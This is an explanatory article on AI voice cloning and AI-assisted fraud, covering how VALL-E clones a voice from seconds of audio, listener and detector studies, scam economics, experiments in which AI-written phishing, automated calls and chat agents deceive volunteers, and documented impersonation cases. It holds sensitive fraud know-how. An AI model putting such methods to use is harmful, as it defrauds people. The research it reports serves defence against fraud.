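# "Exponential scams": AI voice cloning and mass personalized fraud

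## The 2023 forecast and how voice cloning works

"Exponential scams" is a phrase from "The AI Dilemma", a March 2023 talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin about the risks of releasing artificial intelligence quickly. They did not define the phrase, but in context it seems to mean fraud that becomes cheap, personal and possible on a mass scale with generative AI, which is software that produces new text, sound or images.

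The two most important technologies here are voice clones and large language models. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, made by a computer from a recording of them. A fraudster can use one to phone a mother while posing as her son, or an accountant while posing as his boss. Voice clones are a type of deepfake, which is AI-made audio, video or images that show real people saying or doing things they did not. A large language model is an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text to write messages and hold conversations, so a fraudster can use it to compose a different approach for every target. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites a case of voice-clone fraud from 2019, before the phrase "exponential scams" was in use.

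### The talk and its critics

Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, and were known for *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary attacking social media. NBC introduced Harris as Google's former design ethicist in an interview from the same spring, transcribed as *Video Link*. The two men turned to AI in January 2023, when people inside AI laboratories called them, as Harris recalled in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). They interviewed about a hundred leading people in AI and took the resulting presentation to New York, Washington and San Francisco. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris said the aim was to show that "we could predict the future" AI would bring, so it is fair to grade the talk as a forecast.

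The phrase "exponential scams" appears once in The Singju Post's transcript of the talk. Harris included it in a list of harms, between automated fake religions and "reality collapse", without elaborating. Earlier in the talk, Raskin described a technology, new in the previous three months, that could listen to three seconds of a voice and then keep talking in it. He played a clip that switched from a real speaker to the machine partway through. He then imagined how a criminal might use the technology. The criminal calls a child, pretends to have the wrong number and records a little of the child's speech, then calls the parents in the child's voice and asks for a forgotten social security number. Raskin said that within a week of thinking this up, he and Harris learned that other people had also thought of it and had started scamming.

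That passage contains two claims that can be checked against evidence. The first is that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. The second is Raskin's statement about 2023 that "this is the year that all content-based verification breaks". Content-based verification means identifying someone by how they sound, look or write. The claim does not cover call-back checks, which involve hanging up and dialing a number already known to be the person's, because they don't rely on any of those things.

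Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies, criticized the talk in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She called it moral panic and objected to the speakers describing software as a monster. She also challenged their most dramatic statistic, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. By her account, the survey behind it went to people who had attended two machine-learning conferences, and 17 percent of them responded. Only 162 people answered the question about losing control, and 81 of them gave 10 percent or more.

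She has a good case on the statistic. Eighty-one people were half of those who answered the survey, far fewer than half of all AI researchers. But the fraud forecast does not depend on that survey, and her article never mentions the three-second voice or the call to the parents. It lists deepfakes among the real problems that the talk distracts people from, and she had warned about them herself in November 2022. Her complaint about the speakers' manner does apply to the forecast. Harris compared identity checks to the locks on society's doors and announced that "we just unlocked all those locks", based on a demonstration clip and word of some early scams. When speakers present a possibility as a fact, their claims need to be checked against measurements.

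### Three meanings of "exponential"

Harris and Raskin mostly used "exponential" to describe technology. Harris told the audience not to judge the three-second clone by how frightening it seemed that day, because it would keep improving exponentially. Their evidence for this kind of growth was about AI in general. For example, professional forecasters in a 2021 contest expected AI to reach 52 percent accuracy on competition mathematics in four years, but it passed 50 percent in less than one.

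For anyone counting money, exponential growth is something narrower. Losses grow exponentially if they rise by the same percentage every year:

L(t) = L(0) × (1 + g)^t

Here L(0) is the loss in the starting year, g is the yearly growth rate and t is the number of years. Losses double in three years at 26 percent annual growth and in a little over seven at 10 percent. The formula fits any fraud whose losses grow by a steady percentage each year, whether or not AI drives the growth.

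In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "very many", and "exponential blackmail", another item on Harris's list, reads most naturally that way. If a fall in the cost of scam calls multiplied their number by ten and the number then stayed flat, there would be very many scams but no continuing growth.

Losses may also not grow as fast as cloning improves, however fast that is. Once a listener cannot tell the clone from the person, a better clone gains the fraudster nothing with that listener. Measurements of voice quality are therefore evidence about whether the technology is improving exponentially, but only loss records can show whether losses are growing that way too.

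### From a short recording to a voice

Sun and colleagues divide synthetic speech into three types. Text-to-speech reads a text aloud in some voice. Voice conversion changes one person's speech into another person's voice, keeping the words. Voice cloning uses a sample of a particular person's speech to read a text aloud in that person's voice.

Raskin's description fits VALL-E, a Microsoft voice-cloning system that *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) presented in January 2023. VALL-E treats sound the way a language model treats text. A language model works on tokens, which are items from a fixed list, and predicts which one comes next. Raw audio is instead a series of measurements, 24,000 per second at the quality VALL-E used, each with 65,536 possible values. A separate program, called a neural codec, therefore first compresses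 the recording into tokens. It cuts each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight tokens, each from a list of 1,024 entries. The first token captures the rough shape of the sound, including much of what identifies the speaker, and each later token corrects what the earlier ones missed. Three seconds of speech become 225 slices, or 1,800 tokens.

The text, meanwhile, becomes a string of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The model receives the phonemes of the sample, the phonemes of the new sentence and the sample's tokens, and it continues the token sequence as if the same speaker had gone on talking. For the first token in each slice, it estimates

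p(c₁, …, c_T | x, s) = p(c₁ | x, s) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, s) × … × p(c_T | c₁, …, c_{T−1}, x, s)

where c_t is the token for slice t, x is the phonemes and s is the sample. In words, each new token depends on the text, the sample and everything generated so far. A companion model fills in the seven finer tokens for each slice, and the codec then runs in reverse and turns the tokens into sound.

Three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, even though they don't capture everything about it, because the model has already learned the general patterns of how voices differ. It learned them from 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings by about 7,000 speakers, so the sample only has to indicate which voice to produce. Wang and colleagues showed this by withholding the sample from the model that generates the first tokens. The word error rate stayed at 5.9 percent, while an automatic score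 for similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

Given a sample, VALL-E produced strong results for its time. Six native speakers rated likeness on a five-point scale for 40 test cases. Clones made from three-second samples scored 4.38, compared with 4.5 for real recordings. On a different set of speakers with more varied accents, the clones scored 3.81 and the real recordings 4.29. VALL-E also reproduced the sample's emotion and room echo, which matters for distress scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in an emergency. But it sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, it did worse with accents, and its training data consisted almost entirely of people reading aloud. When the samples of the accented speakers were ten seconds long instead of three, an automatic likeness score rose from 0.38 to 0.48.

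The three-second claim rested on a real result, but one obtained from read English speech with a handful of judges. Other researchers gave more cautious estimates of how much audio cloning needs. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), written a few months after the talk, puts the requirement at "a few seconds to minutes" and notes that low-cost commercial services already offered cloning. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, told a Senate committee that "as little as 30 seconds" would be enough (Farid 2024, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*). The difference is small in practice, because many people have half a minute of speech online.

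The quality has since caught up with the claim. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes Microsoft's successor system, which reached parity with human speech for speakers absent from its training data. The systems that Sun and colleagues survey produce near-human likeness, control style more finely and run in real time or close to it, and one works in 16 languages. This speed makes live conversation possible. Software transcribes what the other person says, a language model composes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. The British telephone company O2 has used such an agent, named Daisy, to waste fraudsters' time. The same combination can run a scam call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an automated caller of this kind got sensitive information from participants at substantial rates.

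Sun and colleagues list remaining weaknesses in voice cloning, including poor coverage of under-represented accents, flat or wandering intonation, and sensitivity to short or noisy samples, whose background noise can carry into the clone. A few words recorded over the phone during a "wrong number" call are close to the worst possible sample. The recording step is now the least realistic part of Raskin's scenario, since a fraudster can usually find a cleaner, longer recording.

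### What listeners can hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran the largest of the recent listening tests, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from only two recordings each, and played clips to 604 people in two experiments.

In the identity experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one of the two was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83 percent of the time, the source of the often-repeated figure of about 80 percent. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11 percent, so listeners were not saying "same" to everything.

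The other 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them real, and had to say which were AI. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent on scripted clips and 77 percent on unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This advice is sensible, although the follow-up was too small to separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

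Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave the cloning software more to work with, about four minutes per speaker, and their listeners did worse. Fifty people in Britain heard 40 human voices and 40 clones. They called 62 percent of the human voices human, and 58 percent of the clones. A repeat with 50 new listeners gave 72 and 70 percent. The researchers also computed a measure of sensitivity called d′:

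d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of human voices that a listener calls human, F is the share of clones that the listener calls human, and z converts each share into units of the normal distribution. A value of zero means the listener cannot tell the two apart. The averages were 0.10 and 0.13, and only 0.13 differed reliably from zero. For generic synthetic voices, which imitate nobody in particular, the same measure was 1.30 and 2.93, so listeners could still tell those from human voices. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, which made the task harder. In the American experiment, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all of real people and contained sounds of that kind.

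Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024. In an earlier experiment, published in 2023 and summarized by Sun and colleagues, listeners spotted about 73 percent of fakes made by older systems. The studies differ too much to give a precise date, but they suggest that, for short clips of unfamiliar voices, Raskin's forecast was about a year early but right about the direction.

Unlike these volunteers, a parent on the telephone knows the child's voice well, which should help. But a parent who hears a child crying is not sitting quietly at a computer with instructions to listen for artifacts, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory for that reason. Neither experiment measured which effect is larger.

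Bhatti and colleagues tested whether people could recognize AI voices in the openings of scam calls. Twenty-two Americans each judged 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, eight by AI and eight by people, about bank, tax, lottery and prize frauds. On average they got 37.5 percent right, and their d′ was near zero. These results are consistent with guessing, though Bhatti and colleagues read them as worse than chance. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which was scored as wrong, so someone who chose it for a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would average 37.5 percent. Majorities judged six of the eight AI clips to be human, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven in either direction 29 percent of the time. The clips came from only two human readers and two synthetic voices. The synthetic voices were generic, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can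 detect impersonation. Like the larger studies, it found little ability to hear the difference, but it is weak evidence on its own and is in tension with the finding by Lavan and colleagues that generic voices are the easy ones to detect.

Practice does not obviously help people detect artificial voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

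### Automatic detectors on unfamiliar audio

Some banks also use software to identify customers by voice, and by mid-2023 *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* cited reports that clones had got past such systems. The usual countermeasure is a detector, a program trained on labeled examples to distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Researchers commonly grade detectors by equal error rate. They adjust the alarm threshold until the percentage of fakes the detector misses equals the percentage of real voices it flags, and report that percentage.

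Detectors are nearly perfect on audio that resembles their training data but can fail badly on other audio. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source models on fakes that had circulated in 2024, measuring them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. For audio, AUC fell by 48 percent on average from earlier benchmarks, which left many models near 0.5, the level of guessing. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) found an error rate about 30 times higher when the fakes came from eight speech systems that the detector had not trained on. The gap had not closed by October 2026. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reported that one detector had an equal error rate of 0.03 percent on a public collection called In-the-Wild and 31.94 percent on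 another test set.

The best detector in *DetectZoo* (2026) did better, with an error rate of 1.2 percent, but it was tested on In-the-Wild, the same collection on which the other detector looked flawless before failing elsewhere. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect fakes made with newer cloning software. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites 13.5 percent as the best equal error rate among commercial detectors on newly made fakes. Phone calls add another difficulty, because most detectors expect a complete recording. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes live, streaming audio as little studied.

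An error rate of 13.5 percent would produce many false alarms because cloned calls are likely to be rare among all calls. If one call in a thousand were cloned, a figure chosen only for illustration, a phone that screened every call at that error rate would raise about 156 false alarms for each clone it caught. At 1.2 percent, it would still raise about twelve.

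## Two views of what cheap AI does to fraud

Most people who answer a scam message will never pay, and the fraudster loses time on each of these false alarms. Cormac Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) presents an economic model of this problem, which helps explain why people disagree about AI and fraud. One view is that the labor of writing, calling and keeping up a deception used to limit fraud, and that AI removes this limit. The other is that labor was already cheap, and that the difficulty of moving stolen money and getting past spam filters limits fraud more.

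### Why the emails were so bad

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why scammers who offered a share of a West African fortune didn't lie about where they were. In one online catalog of scam emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria, a country already notorious for this fraud. He argued that the story works as a filter. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long exchange that a person has to conduct. An absurd story puts off people who would later grow suspicious and back out, and the few who still reply are the most likely to pay. A more plausible story would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

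Suppose that a fraction d of a population would pay if approached. Each of them brings a net gain of G, while effort spent on anyone else costs C and brings nothing. Approaching everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1 percent would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Herley guessed that perhaps 1 person in 10,000 would fall for the Nigerian story, or fewer, which would require a gain of about 10,000 times the cost. The fraudster therefore has to be selective and pursue only people who look promising. How selective depends on

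(1 − d)/d × C/G

When the fraudster loosens the standard for choosing targets, the share of payers reached must grow at least this many times as fast as the share of non-payers reached, or the extra effort loses money. In one of Herley's examples, when payers became ten times rarer, the number of victims fell by a factor of about 1,000, because there were fewer payers to find and the fraudster had to pass over a larger share of them.

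In the formula, cutting the cost C to a tenth lowers the threshold about as much as making payers ten times as common. In that example, the cut would produce roughly 100 times as many victims without anyone becoming more gullible. Herley wrote before chatbots and did not draw this conclusion, but his formula provides the best theoretical argument that AI multiplies fraud.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, spelled out the argument a few weeks after "The AI Dilemma". The most labor-intensive part of a scam is persuading those who respond to send money, which can take months, so they thought that testing whether ChatGPT wrote better phishing emails focused on the wrong step. A chatbot can do the persuading in any language, so one scammer could run "hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel, night and day". The scammer could also replace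 the ridiculous opening with a subtler one that more people would believe. Chatbots' tendency to confidently make things up would also be useful, since a con artist has to improvise. Schneier and Raghavan expected defenses to catch up eventually, but only after a large increase in scams.

### When cheaper contacts stop helping

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here. A fraudster's average profit per contact is

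p × v − c

where p is the share of people who pay, v is the average take and c is the cost of a contact. This is Herley's condition for approaching everyone, with the cost of the successful contacts also taken out of the gain. Let p be 0.1 percent and v be $1,000, so that the average contact brings in $1. If a contact costs $2, the fraudster loses $1 each time and has no business. If AI cuts the cost to $0.10, each contact earns $0.90, and the fraudster should make as many as possible.

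Now suppose that the fraudster can launder only 50 payments a month. It takes 50,000 contacts to get 50 payments, which leaves a profit of $45,000. Another 50,000 contacts would cost $5,000 and add no income. Cutting the cost of each contact to one cent would raise the monthly profit only to $49,500. In this example AI creates a new fraud, but the limit on laundering keeps it from growing past 50 payments a month.

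A fraudster who can contact many people cheaply can get around the cap a little by reserving the 50 payments for the richest victims, which raises v. Growth would still depend on how much money those victims have and how fast the fraudster can find more ways to launder it.

Herley himself made much of the case for such limits. In the 2012 paper he noted that "few programs output cash", and a year earlier *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) had applied this point to stolen bank passwords. American rules protect customers whose passwords are stolen, and transfers made with a stolen password can be reversed. A thief therefore needs a mule, someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. In a talk, *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing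 Is Wrong*, Herley said that "passwords are not the bottleneck in the cybercrime pipeline". Mules are hard to recruit, so stealing more passwords doesn't yield proportionally more money.

If passwords were not the bottleneck, persuasive messages may not be either, but the argument only partly carries over. Victims of distress and romance scams send the money themselves, so the fraudster doesn't depend on a transfer that the bank can reverse. Cryptocurrency gives fraudsters another way to move money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Limits on laundering may well constrain a small operator, but the largest syndicates have evidently found ways to launder more.

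Spam filters look like a weaker limit, at least for email. They tend to block domains that send too many messages, so a fraudster has to keep buying new ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that this costs about one cent per email.

Filters could improve by using language models too. In the same work, the best model flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 percent of legitimate mail would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 18.

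### From a click to a payment

Most experiments on AI-written fraud test spear phishing, in which a deceptive message uses facts about its recipient, and count clicks on a link. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, offered them $5 and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of email. Ordinary phishing emails drew clicks from 12 percent of recipients. Emails by human experts drew clicks from 54 percent, as did emails that AI researched and wrote without help. When a person checked the AI's work first, 56 percent clicked. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version, gives the same rates.

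AI had improved quickly by this measure. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by Heiding, Schneier and others, GPT-written emails got 30 to 44 percent, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails people designed using a set of persuasion rules.

The 2024 tie between AI and experts is weaker evidence of equal skill than it appears. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. It also compared AI emails tailored to each person with a single email the experts had written for their whole group, a general invitation to join research projects. That is a fair test of what a fraudster can afford, but it doesn't show whether AI writes as well as an expert who tailors an email to one target.

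Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They multiplied the chance of a click by the chance that a click leads to a payment and by an industry estimate of $136 per successful attack. With their middle assumption, an AI email brings in

0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72

and costs five cents plus about a minute of someone's time. An expert's email brings in about the same amount but takes half an hour, so at American wages it loses money.

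The estimate's conversion rate of 0.0235 is weak because Heiding and colleagues had no credible figure for fraud and instead used the median rate at which legitimate marketers turn clicks into sales. They acknowledge that their calculation also omits the time it takes to turn a click into money, the labor that Herley, and Schneier and Raghavan, considered the main expense. The estimate shows that AI makes the opening message far cheaper, which nobody disputes, but it shows little about the rest of the scam.

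In a much larger experiment since then, emails that a person wrote individually got more clicks than emails personalized by AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 addresses at a German university as part of its security training. The click rate was 10.0 percent for emails that AI personalized from web searches, 3.7 percent for a generic AI-written email and 4.1 percent for a generic human-written one. It was 24.2 percent for emails that a researcher wrote individually to 100 recipients, spending seven minutes on each. The AI emails cost about three cents each.

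The AI's score probably understates what a determined criminal could achieve. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own hardware, and in an informal trial a commercial chatbot produced better profiles of the targets. The university had also warned its staff that test emails were coming. But the spam filter had been set to let through emails from the server the researchers used. When they ran their emails through the university's filter, it flagged only one of 3,949, though they note that the repeated sender names could have exposed the campaign.

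The benefit of personalization may also be smaller than those averages suggest. Only people with some information online could get a personalized email, while the generic ones also went to people with none, who clicked less. Among recipients with an online presence, click rates ranged from 5.6 to 7.6 percent for the generic AI email and from 6.3 to 12.7 percent for the personalized ones, depending on how much information was available. The advantage is therefore closer to 1.5-fold than to the nearly threefold headline result. Personalization helped least with the people about whom the most was public. The AI had more material on them but used it less directly, and its emails moved away from the facts that would have made them convincing.

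Older people are a more worrying target than university staff, and Heiding and Reuters tested chatbot-written phishing emails on them in 2025. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that 108 American seniors volunteered to receive the emails and about 11 percent clicked. The test shows that chatbot emails can fool some older people, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made the emails more effective.

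Click rates are also hard to convert into losses because some people who click will talk for a while and then back out. In Herley's model, the Nigerian story keeps these people away. While humans had to handle the follow-up, a more enticing email could reduce profits by attracting more of them. The value of the extra clicks therefore depends on whether AI can also handle the follow-up.

### Automated calls and automated affection

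Phone scams have traditionally needed a human caller for every conversation. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) ran the automated-caller experiment mentioned earlier, using a ready-made synthetic voice rather than a clone. They recruited 240 people online to play employees of a fictitious company that had some confidential information. The caller got confidential information from 52 percent of them, including 77 percent of those who had received no warning about such calls and 33 percent of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

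Those costs are low enough to make mass calling plausible, and the effect of the warnings is encouraging. But the participants were giving away made-up secrets of a made-up employer. They had agreed to take a call, so the experiment didn't test whether strangers would answer. It also had no human callers for comparison. A disclosed password can lead to theft, but people may be much more careful with their own savings than with secrets in a role-play.

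Gressel and colleagues studied a slower fraud, which they call romance-baiting. The scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks of text messages, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In their experiment, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, a person and an AI agent, believing both to be people. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more. On the last day, ten of them (46 percent) installed a harmless app that the AI recommended, while four (18 percent) did so for the human partner.

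This study is the best direct evidence that AI can do the persuading, because it measured both trust and an action that followed from it. But it was small, and its comparison between AI and human partners was weak. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not professional scammers, and the two partners recommended different apps. Volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so they couldn't stop replying as a real target might. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings.

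Gressel and colleagues also generated 250 romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through three commercial content filters, none of which correctly identified any of them. The conversations are friendly until someone asks for money, so they contain little for a filter to detect. A more recent paper, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), tested whether language models would run an advance-fee scam in an online marketplace. Its scenarios involved no people, so it provides evidence about the models' safeguards but not about how victims would respond.

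### Labor in the scam compounds

Organized crime made conversation cheap before chatbots arrived. Syndicates in Southeast Asia traffic people into guarded compounds and force them to run scams. In 2023, Schneier and Raghavan wondered whether AI would replace this forced labor. To investigate, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors who had worked at the lowest level, along with some managers and technical staff.

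Scam work appears well suited to automation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found targets and built trust with them, mostly by following scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from the chat history. A minority of the insiders described trials in which AI helped one worker chat with several victims at once.

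Yet none of the insiders reported that AI had completely taken over the trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than the models. This is the best evidence that labor was not the limit for the largest operations. It comes from people whom aid groups and personal contacts could reach, and it describes 2024 and 2025. Gressel and colleagues expect operations to shift toward AI as models get cheaper and police raids make compounds riskier to run.

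Even then, the work done by the other 13 percent of the Myanmar division would remain: managing the operation, running its technology, laundering the money and persuading victims to make large payments. Insiders said syndicates gave this last job only to their most skilled people, because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. If AI did all the chatting for free and the division somehow moved its entire staff into the remaining jobs, it could handle at most about eight times as many victims (100/13). To grow further, it would have to hire more people or automate the jobs that syndicates were least willing to hand over.

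## Documented cases and what stopped them

Experiments can show that a cloned voice would fool people, but documenting a real case also requires evidence that the voice was cloned. The best evidence is a confession or a recording that experts can analyze. A criminal charge or a company's confirmation is weaker because outsiders usually can't examine the evidence behind it. The weakest evidence is the victim's belief that they recognized the voice, and most reports of scams targeting families include only that.

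In one well-documented case, from January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got an automated call that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them to skip the state's primary. Recordings of the call exist, and the political consultant who commissioned it admitted doing so. The evidence in the fraud cases below is weaker.

| Case | Loss | Evidence that AI imitated someone |
|---|---|---|
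| Jennifer DeStefano, Arizona, 2023 | None | The mother recognized the voice |
| Sharon Brightwell, Florida, 2025 | $15,000 | The mother recognized the voice |
| Deborah Del Mastro, California, 2026 | $5,400 | The mother recognized the voice |
| Grandparent scam run from Canada, 2021–2024 | $21 million (alleged) | None alleged |
| British energy firm, 2019 | €220,000 | An insurer's account, based on what the victim heard |
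| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | About $25.6 million | Police and company confirmation |
| Ferrari, 2024 | None | Press reports citing unnamed people |
| Guido Crosetto's voice, Italy, 2025 | Nearly €1 million, later frozen | Accounts by the minister and the targets |
| New York indictment, 2024–2026 | $129 million (alleged) | A criminal charge, not yet tried |

### Families

DeStefano told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that she had answered a call from an unknown number and heard her 15-year-old daughter, who was away on a ski trip, sobbing. She said she had never doubted that the voice was her daughter's. A man demanded $1 million, then lowered the demand to $50,000. While DeStefano kept him talking, another mother called the emergency services, and within minutes DeStefano's family had found the daughter safe.

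Brightwell, too, was certain that the voice was her daughter's. The caller cried and said she had been texting while driving and hit a pregnant woman. A supposed lawyer then asked for $15,000 in bail, which Brightwell handed to a courier in cash. The scammers demanded another $30,000 before her family reached her daughter at work.

In the most recent of the three cases, a man told Del Mastro that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and she heard what sounded like her daughter having a panic attack. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that Del Mastro followed instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. The caller told her to pick up her daughter at a grocery store. When nobody was there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work all along. The headline presents the cloning as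 fact, but the article's evidence for it is that Del Mastro recognized the voice.

A victim recognizing a voice is poor evidence that it was cloned, because people also mistook a stranger's voice for a relative's before cloning was available. In 2017 the FBI described fake kidnapping calls that opened with a woman screaming for help, probably in a recording. Frightened parents who took the voice for their child's would often blurt out the child's name, which the caller then used.

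News coverage also favors victims who believed the voice was real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters play the same recorded sob to 10,000 parents and 1 percent mistake it for their own child. Those 100 will all say it sounded exactly like their child, while the other 9,900 will hang up and have nothing to report. A reporter who interviewed only the 100 would conclude that the fraudsters had cloned 100 voices.

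A Vermont prosecution shows how much money distress scams can make with ordinary voices. In March 2025, federal prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam that allegedly took $21 million from older people in more than 40 states. According to the Justice Department's announcement, callers in and around Montreal posed as grandchildren who had been in a car crash and needed bail. Accomplices posed as their lawyers and told victims that a court order barred them from discussing the case. Prosecutors did not allege voice cloning in the announcement. Brightwell heard almost the same story, so her caller's success is not evidence that AI was involved.

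The three mothers may still have been right. Cloning was cheap and easy by 2025, and a fraudster who found a daughter's videos online would have had good reason to clone her voice. But we can't tell from these cases how common cloning is, or whether it makes distress scams more successful.

### Companies and public figures

The corporate cases are versions of business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to get a company to send money. The scammer often moves from email to the telephone.

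The 2019 case that Sun and colleagues cite is probably the fraud against a British energy firm. Its chief executive believed he was talking to his boss at the German parent company, who wanted an urgent payment to a Hungarian supplier. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, told The Wall Street Journal that the chief executive had recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The insurer had reason to investigate because it covered the loss, but its evidence of cloning was largely the chief executive's impression of the voice.

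The evidence is better in the case of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance worker in its Hong Kong office suspected phishing when he got a message about a secret transaction. He then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. As Arshad recounts, he set aside his doubts because he recognized their faces and voices, but all of these people were fake. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing footage, and that the figures on screen mostly gave orders. If so, the fraud did not require an AI that could hold a conversation.

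A Ferrari executive received messages about a confidential acquisition that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. In a call that followed, the voice convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed that it sounded slightly mechanical. Bloomberg reported the episode, citing unnamed people familiar with it, and Ferrari declined to discuss the details.

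In February 2025, fraudsters posing as Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff phoned some of the country's richest business people. They asked for money to free kidnapped journalists and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced to a Dutch account and froze. The main evidence that the fraudsters used an AI voice clone is that the voice sounded like Crosetto to the people who heard it.

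An earlier French case makes it harder to say what cloning added. From 2015, fraudsters impersonated France's defense minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people to help pay ransoms for hostages. They made their requests by telephone and by video call, using a silicone mask for the video calls. They took more than €50 million, far more than the Italian scheme is known to have collected.

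### The New York indictment

The largest alleged losses are in an indictment that federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed on November 5, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names the defendants as Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. In the release, "super intelligence" means what news reports call AI, not a machine more capable than people.

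According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment covers July 2024 to February 2026. The fraud typically began with a message to an employee, apparently from the company's chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. In phone or video calls, the group allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive then referred the employee to another impostor, posing as a lawyer at a large international firm, who eventually gave instructions for a wire transfer.

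People seem to have done much of this work. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a small website's summary of the release, describes Soall as mainly playing British lawyers. He allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with language meant to persuade employees not to talk to their colleagues. Like the scam compounds whose most skilled staff handled the largest payments, this group apparently had a person secure the money.

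Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds. The money went to accounts in nine countries (Li, 2026, *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*) and from there into cryptocurrency. Hazan allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. If that is even roughly true, this group was not limited by its ability to launder money.

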